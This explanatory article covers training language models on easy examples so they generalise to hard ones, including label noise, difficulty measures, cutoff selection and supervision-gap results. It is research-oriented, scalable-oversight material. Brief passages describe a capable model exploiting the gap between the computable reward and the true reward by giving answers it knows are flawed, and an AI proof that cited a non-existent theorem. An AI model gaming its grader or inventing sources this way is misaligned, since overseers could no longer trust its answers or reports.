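# Generalising from easy to hard examples when training language models

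## Why hard examples are difficult to train on

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard test examples after training only on easier ones. Researchers study it, mostly in language models, because people answer easy questions reliably but make many more mistakes on hard ones. Suppose a developer has a large collection of school mathematics problems with correct solutions and wants a model that solves research-level problems. Training the model directly on research-level problems requires someone who can write the solutions, or at least judge the ones a model has written, and few people can do either.

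First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research, illustrates how few graded examples experts can produce for hard problems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten problems that the contributors had solved but not yet published. One problem had taken its contributors several days to solve, and another had taken four or five months. To grade the systems' 39 solutions, the organisers recruited about 30 specialists, assigned two or three to each solution and held a two-day meeting at Harvard. All this work would provide only 39 graded examples for training.

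Without such a panel, mistakes get through. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes one from the project's first batch. OpenAI thought its model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. If it had used its first judgement as a training label, the label would have been wrong.

Models have since become much better at such problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports results for the third batch, whose solutions came out in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten problems right, and ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls commercial models, got nine. Grading each submission still took two or three referees. As models improve, labels become unreliable only on harder problems, which fewer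 people are able to check.

Formal mathematics is the large exception. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a wrong proof fails the check no matter who wrote it. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* how Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as seventeen million lines of Lean, and how a public process certified it within a day without journal refereeing. As Fukui points out, someone still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Once that is settled, the developer has correct verdicts at any level of difficulty. Medical diagnoses and research plans have no such checker, and neither do proofs in ordinary prose until someone formalises them.

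### How developers train a language model

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Later training uses far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with labels, which are the answers, solutions or scores that training treats as correct. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those labels more likely outputs.

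In-context learning and linear probes both leave the model's parameters unchanged. For in-context learning, the developer puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the new question. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used eight or ten. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal state $z$ for each candidate answer, computes a score $w^\top z$ and picks the answer with the highest score. Training sets only the weights $w$.

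In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer doesn't have to supply worked solutions, but still needs a grader that can tell good answers from bad ones. All of these methods are usually compared with the zero-shot baseline, which is the pretrained model's performance with no examples in the prompt and no further training.

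### Difficulty, error rate and cutoff

Write $x$ for an example, $d$ for its difficulty and $y$ for its true answer. The developer does not have $y$. What the developer has is a supplied label $\tilde{y}$, which is wrong with probability

$$e(d) = \Pr(\tilde{y} \neq y \mid d),$$

and the trouble starts because $e(d)$ rises with $d$. The developer can respond by choosing a cutoff $c$ and leaving out every example with $d > c$.

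As an invented example, suppose there are five levels of difficulty, with 1,000 labelled examples at each, and the model will face level 5 problems.

| Cutoff $c$ | Error rate at that level, $e(c)$ | Examples kept | Wrong labels kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3% | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 10% | 3,000 | 140 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 4,000 | 390 | 9.8% |
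| 5 | 40% | 5,000 | 790 | 15.8% |

At $c = 3$ the labels are mostly right, but no training example is within one level of the problems that matter. Raising the cutoff to 5 adds 1,350 correct labels and 650 wrong ones at levels 4 and 5. The overall share of wrong labels, 15.8%, understates the problem, because the share is 40% among the examples that most resemble the target. The 40% figure is invented but plausible, since Hase and colleagues cite error rates as high as 40% for people with or studying for PhDs on sufficiently specialised physics problems. Real collections also tend to contain fewer examples at the hardest levels, so the developer would probably have fewer than 1,000 at level 5.

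### Noise, systematic error and cost

The rate $e(d)$ counts all wrong labels equally, but the kind of mistake matters a great deal. In January 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science team published recommended research directions that included scalable oversight, the problem of designing supervision that keeps working as AI systems become more capable, eventually more capable than their supervisors. The team wrote that labels for tasks at or beyond the frontier of human knowledge become noisy and expensive, and may contain systematic errors.

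Random errors are the least harmful kind of label error. If 40% of the labels on four-option multiple-choice questions are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the right answer still receives 60% of the labels and each wrong option about 13%. With enough examples, a model that learns which answer is most probable therefore learns the right one. A large model can also memorise individual wrong labels, which is a real danger, but random errors contain no rule that the model could apply to new questions.

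Anthropic's example of noise is experts who agree that a correct solution exists but disagree about what it is. This happened among First Proof's referees. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a set of graded proofs from the 39 solutions in First Proof's second batch. It excluded one system's error-ridden solutions, then removed those on which the referees disagreed, which were close to half of the rest. That left 16 solutions, 13 of them flawed and 3 correct. Some of the disagreement may have been mild, because referees chose among four grades, and two referees could both accept a proof but differ over revisions.

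The same 40% of labels could instead be wrong because the annotators all overlook the same special case, and 40% of the questions involve it. The model that fits these labels best also overlooks the special case, and more data of the same kind only reinforces the mistake. Label error that follows a pattern a model can learn and reproduce is called systematic error. It can't be distinguished from noise using $e(d)$ alone.

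Anthropic's team describes the danger in terms of two rewards. The true reward, $R^*$, goes to answers that are correct. The reward the developer can compute, $R$, goes to answers that human judges believe are correct. A model capable enough to predict the difference $R - R^*$ can earn a high reward by exploiting it. The team compares this to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and learns to give the answers that get good marks, including answers the student knows are flawed.

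The First Proof solutions illustrate flaws that training could reinforce if a grader missed them. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions often covered the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. One solution deduced the statement it was supposed to prove from an essentially equivalent theorem, which it attributed to a published paper that contains no such theorem. All three referees caught this. A grader who trusted citations would have accepted the solution, and reinforcement learning against that grader would reward the model for inventing theorems.

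Cost is linked to the other two, because a developer can spend money to reduce noise. If one referee misjudges a proof 20% of the time, the majority verdict of three referees who err independently is wrong about 10% of the time, but costs three times as much. The same budget can therefore buy many labels, or a third as many with fewer errors. Extra referees don't help with systematic error, because if all three miss the same mistake, the majority verdict is wrong too.

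### Elicitation and teaching

Discarding all examples above the difficulty cutoff avoids most of these errors. Whether a model trained on the remaining examples can solve hard problems depends on what it could already do. Training that gets a model to use knowledge it already has is called elicitation, as distinct from teaching, which adds new knowledge.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use simple mathematical models to explain why elicitation can need so little data. A pretrained model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". The model can produce all of these, and a single example is enough to show which kind of reply the developer wants. More generally, if $m$ rules are equally plausible and one example fits only one of them, that example removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty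 about the rule. With eight rules, that is three bits, even if the label is just yes or no.

If a task requires $n$ separate concepts that the model lacks, and each training example shows one of them at random, the model needs on average $n(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n})$ examples, or roughly $n \log n$, to see them all. For 50 concepts, that is about 225 examples. But if ten of the 50 occur only in problems above the difficulty cutoff, easy examples will never show them, however many the model trains on.

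This distinction therefore determines what easy data can achieve. The solution written for one First Proof problem, on random processes, relies on estimates from the stochastic sewing lemma, which no school problem contains. If the model picked up the lemma in pretraining, practice on school problems might conceivably be enough to get it to write careful, complete arguments that use the lemma. Otherwise, school problems cannot help with that step.

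Unfortunately the two situations can look identical beforehand. As Donoway and colleagues note, a latent ability and a missing one may give the same zero-shot score. Their proposed measure, excess description length, looks at what happens during training instead:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label used in training, and $\ell$ is the loss on each example, measured before the model, with parameters $\theta_{i-1}$, trains on it. The loss is higher when the model assigns the label a lower probability. The second term is the loss the finished model $\theta^*$ would have on $n$ new examples. The difference estimates how much the model learned that generalises to new examples. If the labels are purely random, the expected difference is zero, however long the training runs.

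In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start as examples are added, because the model learns most of what it needs from the first few. In teaching, it may rise for a while as concepts accumulate. Donoway and colleagues present their models as simplified illustrations, but they preview experiments on language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters that show the same contrast. Teaching a model multiplication beforehand turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and cut the information that task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

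Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning often elicits abilities a model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. So few parameters leave little room to encode a new skill. Hase and colleagues interpret their own results similarly. A handful of easy examples seemed to draw out relevant knowledge largely regardless of how hard the question was, and they do not conclude that the examples taught entirely new skills. However, their experiments needed known answers for scoring, so they could not test unsolved questions, and they could not rule out that the pretraining data included some of the test questions.

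### The trade-off

The Alignment Science team at Anthropic asked, as an open research question, how supervision with good labels on unrepresentative tasks trades off against supervision with poor labels on representative ones. This is roughly the choice between $c = 3$ and $c = 5$ in the table above. The team expected training on easy tasks to be especially useful where the labels on hard tasks are systematically wrong, since training on those labels rewards a model for imitating the errors. It also asked whether ideas from noisy-label learning, the study of how to train accurate models on partly wrong labels, could help.

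Studies still disagree on how well language models generalise from easy to hard examples. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data worked almost as well as training on hard data in many of their tests, but *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that generalisation drops significantly as the gap in difficulty between training and test examples widens.

The developer with the school problems must first decide how to measure difficulty and where to put the cutoff. The simplest policy is to train only on the examples below it. The developer could also include the hard examples, wrong labels and all, and rely on the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. If labellers can say how unsure they are, the developer can use soft labels, which give each possible answer a probability. Another option is to find the wrong labels and correct or remove them. A weaker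 model might supply the labels, in the hope that the stronger model ends up more accurate than its teacher, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. Or a grader trained on easy problems might score attempts at hard ones, perhaps with the difficulty increasing in stages as the model improves. Whichever method the developer picks, they must still test the finished model on problems nobody has the answer to, and work out whether the method could have taught the model anything it did not already know.

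## Measuring difficulty and setting the cutoff

Before leaving out the hard examples, a developer has to decide which ones they are. Hase and colleagues list five reasons people may find a problem hard: it may require specialist training, take a long time, leave the solver unsure of the answer, divide experts who agree that an answer exists, or need a slow and costly method such as an experiment. No single measure covers all five, so researchers use substitutes, some of which come from people and some from the performance of models.

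### Human measures

Hase and colleagues applied six human measures of difficulty to four sets of questions. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from American schools, and GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from which they took high-school and college questions in mathematics, science and computing. The table gives the levels they counted as easy and hard, and they counted anything in between as medium.

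| Measure | What it records | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade level | Schooling needed to answer | Grades 3–5 (ARC), high school (MMLU) | Grade 8 (ARC), college (MMLU) |
| Expert rating | An expert's judgement, from 1 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cognitive skill | Bloom's taxonomy, from remembering (1) to evaluating (5) | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Question length | Number of words | Below 30th percentile | Above 70th percentile |
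| Answer length | Number of characters | Below 30th percentile | Above 70th percentile |
| Reasoning steps | Steps in a human-written solution | 2–3 (GSM8K), 1–2 (StrategyQA) | 6–11 (GSM8K), 4–5 (StrategyQA) |

A program can estimate difficulty by counting words and characters, while difficulty ratings take an expert's time. Measuring answer length or the number of reasoning steps requires a known solution, which the hardest problems don't have. Question length can be measured without one, but a word problem may be long only because its story is long.

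### Loss and pass rate

The simplest model-based measure of difficulty is a model's loss on an example. Hase and colleagues used a version based on description length. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples, and averaged the probability that these models gave to the label of each test example. An example scores as easy if models get it right after training on very few examples. The researchers used small models because they wanted to know how a 70-billion-parameter model would do on questions that are hard for a weaker model, with the weaker model standing in for human labellers. The method needs models that are reasonably good at the task. Hase and colleagues left GSM8K out when comparing this measure with the others because the small models' losses on it were extremely high. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021)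 proposes a related measure from information theory, which can rate a whole dataset as well as single examples.

A developer can also have a model attempt each question several times, say 16, and record the share of correct answers. This pass rate is easy to interpret but coarse at the extremes. If a model's true success rate on a question is 17%, it will fail all 16 attempts about one time in twenty, so a pass rate of zero doesn't distinguish hard questions from impossible ones.

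Loss and pass rate both compare the model's output with the supplied label, so they can't rank unlabelled problems and are misleading when the label is wrong.

### Item response theory

A pass rate also depends on who took the test. Item response theory, which exam designers use to calibrate questions, separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of whoever answers it. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

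$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}},$$

where $\theta$ is ability and $\beta$ is difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Here are two invented models and two invented questions:

| | Question 1 ($\beta = 0$) | Question 2 ($\beta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A ($\theta = 1$) | 73% | 27% |
| Model B ($\theta = -1$) | 27% | 5% |

For model A on question 2, the exponent is $-(1 - 2) = 1$, so the probability is $1/(1 + e) \approx 0.27$. Model B has the same probability on question 1. If A had tried only question 2 and B only question 1, the pass rates would match and the questions would look equally hard, even though question 2 is two units harder.

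In practice the developer knows neither the abilities nor the difficulties, so software estimates them by finding the values that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. Only the differences between values matter, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any of the probabilities. If every language model has attempted every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the share of language models that got each one right. The Rasch model has an advantage over this simpler measure when some answers are missing from the record.

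Multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses, so a common extension adds a floor $c$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

With four options and $c = 0.25$, model B's chance of answering question 2 correctly rises from 5% to 29%. Other extensions let some questions separate strong from weak models more sharply than others, or cap even the best model's chance below 100%.

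Kordi and colleagues, in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tried these extensions on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of model evaluations. They had results from 4,354 to 5,870 models for each of their six main datasets. The extra parameters made the estimates unstable, because several combinations could explain the same failures. In the version with a cap, questions that no model had solved landed near the middle of the difficulty scale. Kordi and colleagues therefore kept the plain Rasch model. Refitting it with a random quarter of the models left the ranking almost unchanged, and newer models not used in the fit also did worse on questions with higher difficulty estimates.

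### A common scale

In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried to standardise difficulty labels across six datasets. Three of the datasets use people's results on mathematics contests, programming problems from the site Codeforces and chess puzzles from the site Lichess. For the contests, they fitted an item response model to the share of students who solved each problem. The skill of programmers and chess players changes over time, so for them they used Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo chess rating that tracks such changes, and treated each attempt as a game between the person and the problem. For the other three datasets, GSM8K, ARC and WinoGrande (filling a blank in a sentence with one of two options), they fitted item response models to the results of thousands of language models.

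Every problem gets a difficulty score from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty. A contest problem about two people frosting cupcakes scores 0.134 ± 0.044, and one about the number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table scores 0.784 ± 0.018. Scores are comparable only within a dataset. A chess puzzle and a mathematics problem that both score 0.5 may not be equally hard, since no common group of people attempted both.

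To check the model-based ratings, Ding and colleagues asked people which of two problems was harder. The majority of five participants agreed with the ratings on 94% of pairs from GSM8K, 74% from ARC and 73% from WinoGrande, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many participants said they could not easily rank the ARC and WinoGrande pairs. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's team selected the language models whose rankings best matched human judgements, so an unselected group of models would probably match less well.

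### How far the measures agree

Researchers usually compare two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations among their difficulty measures, but the accuracy of Llama 2 70B, their main test model, still fell as difficulty rose on almost every measure. A measure can separate easy from hard questions on average even if it puts many pairs in the wrong order.

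Kordi and colleagues compared human measures of difficulty with their Rasch difficulties and found that most correlations were below 0.3 in size. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. This is probably partly because they used only Level 5 problems, the hardest of MATH's five levels, and a narrow range of difficulty weakens correlations. The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on the same problems. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation for answer length was −0.28. Ranking examples by answer length would therefore give a useful order for competition mathematics but a slightly reversed one for MMLU-Pro.

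Grade level and Rasch difficulty can disagree widely on individual questions. One ARC question for third-graders asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It fell in the hardest tenth by Rasch difficulty, while an eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams fell in the easiest tenth.

Grade levels are only estimates of what students can do, so a fairer comparison uses students' actual results. Li, Chen and colleagues (*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, 2025) used such results for four sets of exam questions, including US medical licensing questions each answered by more than 300 medical students. They estimated how hard each question was for language models by fitting a Rasch model to the answers of 21 of them. The correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students ranged from 0.13 on the medical questions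 to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models. This partly explains the low correlation, because answers that are nearly all correct give little information about which questions are harder.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgements were wrong, although models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. By contrast, in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that Japanese quiz questions were harder for models than for people when the answers were numerical or had no Wikipedia entry.

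Language models' ratings are a poor measure of difficulty. When Li and colleagues asked models to rate questions, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.28 with student difficulty, even though the models were given the correct answers. The ratings also predicted the models' own mistakes poorly. When a model had answered one question wrongly and another correctly, it had rated the first as harder about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

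A linear probe on the model's internal state works better. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 500 rated questions from each of several Easy2Hard-Bench datasets. On held-out questions, the best probe's predictions correlated at 0.88 with difficulty for human contestants on the mathematics contests, and at 0.58 with difficulty for language models on GSM8K. This gap doesn't prove that models represent human difficulty better, because the two figures come from different datasets and the contests span a much wider range of difficulty. A probe needs only the question to predict difficulty, so a developer could train one on problems with known difficulty and use it to rank problems that nobody has solved. Its accuracy beyond the range of its training data would be uncertain.

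Lugoloobi and Russell also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. Probes for human difficulty held steady or improved, while probes for difficulty based on other models lost up to half their accuracy in some layers. This was a single training run, but it is a reason to remeasure difficulty for a model as it trains instead of relying on scores from older models.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

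A high loss can mean that an example is hard or that its label is wrong. Suppose a model gives the supplied label a probability of 10% on two four-option questions, so the loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ on both. The first question is hard, and the model spreads the other 90% evenly over the remaining options. The second is mislabelled, and the model puts nearly all of the other 90% on the right answer. Checking how the remaining probability is distributed helps to distinguish the two cases but isn't conclusive, because a model can also put a high probability on a wrong answer.

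Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, studied this confusion by recording how a model's predictions change during training. If training passes through the data $E$ times, and $p_e(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability of example $i$'s supplied label after pass $e$, they compute

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) - \hat{\mu}_i\big)^2}.$$

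Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is confidence and $\hat{\sigma}_i$ is variability. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, which makes them easy to learn. Examples with high variability are ambiguous to the model. Examples with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and many of them are mislabelled. In one such WinoGrande example, Amy writes neatly and Cynthia writes sloppily, but Amy is wrongly labelled as the careless one.

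Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether low confidence reveals wrong labels by flipping 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, choosing examples that had been easy to learn, and retraining the model. The model's confidence in the flipped labels dropped. Using only the confidence score, a simple classifier then separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly in a balanced test.

The results were less clean on the original data. The classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. The other flagged examples, about a third in WinoGrande and a quarter in SNLI,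 had sound labels and were just hard for the model. The perfect score in the flipping test is weaker evidence than it looks, because wrong labels are easiest to spot on easy examples. Methods that clean a dataset by keeping only low-loss examples also risk discarding hard examples along with mislabelled ones.

Mislabelled questions also distort pass rates and Rasch difficulties, since they look like questions that nobody can solve. Comparing strong and weak models can help identify them. Strong models usually match the label more often than weak ones on a hard question, but may match it less often on a mislabelled one. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from their hardest tenths by hand and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of that dataset's hardest tenth. Their scores therefore mostly reflect real difficulty, but a developer can't assume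 the same when 20% or 40% of the hard labels are wrong.

### Choosing the cutoff

The cutoff is meant to keep out wrong labels, so it should be based on how hard examples are for the labellers. Difficulty for the model affects which of the remaining examples can teach it something. The low correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is partly helpful, because questions that people label easily but the model still gets wrong are useful training data.

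A developer can set the cutoff as follows:

1. Sort the examples into bands by a measure that reflects the labellers' difficulty, such as how often they disagree, how long they take or how much training the question requires.
2. Draw a random sample from each band, ask more reliable experts to label it without seeing the original labels, and count the errors.
3. Check that the error rate rises from band to band. If it doesn't, try another measure. School grade, for instance, would probably reveal little about a professional physicist's mistakes on school science.
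4. Put the cutoff just below the first band with more errors than the developer will accept, and accept fewer if the errors follow a pattern.
5. Keep the audited examples from the harder bands, with their corrected labels, for testing.

Published figures for expert accuracy can provide a rough first check on label quality. Hase and colleagues cite estimates of 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on difficult questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A single expert would therefore mislabel about 10% of MMLU questions and at least 28% of the difficult GPQA questions.

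In this invented example, a developer has 10,000 labelled mathematics problems in five bands of 2,000. The developer audits 200 problems from each band and will accept an error rate of up to 10%.

| Band | Wrong labels found | No agreed answer | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1% | 0.3–3.6% |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 2.5% | 1.1–5.7% |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 6% | 3.5–10.2% |
| 4 | 38 | 0 | 19% | 14.2–25.0% |
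| 5 | 39 | 70 | 19.5–54.5% | not calculated |

Bands 1 and 2 are safe, and band 4 is clearly too noisy. Band 3 is probably acceptable, but its interval extends just past 10%. The developer audits another 200 problems from band 3 and finds 12 more errors, which narrows the interval to 4.1–8.8%, so the developer sets the cutoff between bands 3 and 4. In band 5, the auditors couldn't agree on 70 of the answers. The error rate is 19.5% if all 70 original labels are right and 54.5% if all are wrong, and more auditing of the same kind won't narrow that range.

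The 200 corrected problems from band 4 become a test set, large enough to measure accuracy to within about seven percentage points. The 130 resolved problems from band 5 form a harder test set. Because the auditors agreed on them, they are probably the easier part of that band. A good score on them may therefore overstate how well the model would do on the rest.

The developer then measures how hard each of the 6,000 training problems is for the model by having it attempt each one 16 times. Suppose the model never matches the label on 400 of them. At the audited error rates, bands 1 to 3 started with about 190 wrong labels, and the audit corrected 31, leaving about 160. If the model never produces the same wrong answer as a label, all of these wrong labels are among the 400 problems. They would then make up less than 3% of the training set but about 40% of the problems that look hardest for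 the model. The developer should check the labels on those 400 problems before treating them as too hard to learn from.

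## Training only on examples below the cutoff

The simplest method is to discard every example above the cutoff and train on the rest. The developer in the last example would fine-tune the model on the 6,000 problems in bands 1 to 3, then test it on the corrected problems from bands 4 and 5. The developer can compare the test score with the model's zero-shot accuracy on the same problems to see whether training helped, and with the accuracy of a copy trained on correctly labelled hard examples to see how much accuracy was lost by leaving those out. A developer who needs a cutoff rarely has enough correctly labelled hard examples to train that copy, so researchers study the method on datasets where all the answers are known.

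### Cutoffs and curricula

With a cutoff, the model never trains on the hard examples. This differs from curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2009. A curriculum orders the training examples, usually from easy to hard. Training still includes the hard examples, so the developer needs correct labels for them.

A developer could still arrange the examples below the cutoff from easiest to hardest, but this seems to make little difference. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic arithmetic and logic puzzles up to a set difficulty, and tested them on harder ones. With the same number of training updates, none of the easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy or mixed schedules was consistently better than random order.

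### Supervision gap recovered

Hase and colleagues measure the success of a cutoff by the supervision gap recovered (SGR), the share of the improvement from hard training data that easy training data also delivers:

$$\mathrm{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard test examples. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the training data, and "Unsupervised" is the zero-shot baseline. If a model gets 40% zero-shot, 55% after easy training and 60% after hard training, the SGR is 15/20, or 75%.

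The ratio becomes unstable when hard training barely improves on zero-shot, because the denominator is then close to zero. These invented results show how much a point or two can matter:

| Zero-shot | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| 40% | 56% | 60% | 80% |
| 40% | 41% | 42% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 42% | 100% |
| 40% | 41% | 40% | undefined |
| 40% | 41% | 39% | −100% |

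In the last row, easy training gives the highest of the three accuracies, yet the SGR is −100%. Differences this small can easily arise by chance. With 600 test questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, although some of that error cancels when comparing models on the same questions.

A model can also have a high SGR and still be bad at hard problems. If zero-shot accuracy on hard problems is 2%, and training on easy examples and training on hard examples each raise it to 4%, the SGR is 100% but the model still gets 96% of the hard problems wrong.

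### The first strong positive result

Hase and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model with no training beyond pretraining. Besides in-context learning, they tried linear probes and fine-tuning, both with 160 training examples. They wanted more, but MMLU had only 603 college-level questions, and most of those were needed for testing. They fine-tuned with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They repeated each experiment with five random selections of training examples.

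With in-context learning, the SGR was between 70% and 100% on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Difficulty measure | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade level | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1,588 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC | Cognitive skill | 1,588 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 603 | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 427 | 72% ± 93 |
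| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 |

The evidence is much stronger for ARC than for the other datasets. On StrategyQA, the interval runs from −21% to 165%, so easy training could be anything from slightly harmful to clearly better than hard training. Hase and colleagues also tested whether each SGR differed from zero, and the p-value was about 0.08 for both MMLU and StrategyQA, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Small denominators are probably part of the reason. Across all MMLU questions, including easy ones, ten randomly chosen examples raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%.

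Fine-tuning with QLoRA also gave an SGR of 70–100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but a lower SGR on GSM8K. When the GSM8K test included problems of every difficulty, training on easy data worked as well as training on hard data. The lower SGR therefore appeared only on problems with six or more steps.

The SGR fell when the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions widened. Hase and colleagues tested Llama 2 on college questions after giving it even easier examples, from the school science questions in ARC. The SGR was 74% with examples from 8th grade (ages 13 to 14) and 57% with examples from 3rd grade (ages 8 to 9). One possible explanation for why 3rd-grade examples help at all with college physics is that they only show the model what an answer looks like.

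Format seems to account for some of the improvement. On GSM8K as a whole, eight examples raised Llama 2's accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%, and a model can't learn arithmetic from eight examples. To test whether format explained everything, Hase and colleagues wrote prompts with the same layout as MMLU and StrategyQA but trivial questions, such as whether cheese, an apple, a carrot or bread is usually yellow. All the prompts should have worked equally well if only the layout mattered, but accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, and in three of four comparisons the best prompt was significantly better than the others. The researchers didn't run this test on GSM8K, where format probably matters most.

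Contamination is harder to rule out. If Llama 2 had seen the hard test questions and their answers in pretraining, a few easy examples might have been enough to make it repeat the answers, and the SGR would be high without any generalisation. Hase and colleagues noticed that another model they tested, Qwen-72B, behaved as if it had trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning. They recommended repeating the experiments on private test sets or ones collected after pretraining.

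### Gains close to the training difficulty

Kordi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted each dataset by Rasch difficulty and divided it into ten equal bins. They then fine-tuned a model on each bin separately and tested it on the other nine. They used seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The six datasets were ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, the Level 5 problems from MATH, BBH (a mix of reasoning tasks chosen because models did badly on them) and MuSR (questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries).

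The models usually improved most on bins next to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the easiest bin helped with neighbouring bins, but the benefit shrank quickly from the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. When the training and test bins were far apart in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below zero-shot, whether the training bin was the easier or the harder one. For example, training on the hardest BBH bins made the model worse at easy BBH questions.

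Results varied a good deal by dataset. On ARC, training on any difficulty bin had almost no effect. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalised moderately well across difficulty levels, while the Llama models mostly didn't. Kordi and colleagues conclude that neither easy nor hard data alone gives consistent improvement across the whole range of difficulty.

### Why the results differ

Kordi and colleagues' first explanation for the disagreement is how difficulty was measured. Human and model difficulty correlate weakly, so a set of questions that people find hard includes many that are easy for a model. Moving from lower to higher school grades may therefore increase the difficulty only slightly for the model. This is plausible, but it can't explain the whole disagreement, because Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by the loss of smaller models and the SGR remained high.

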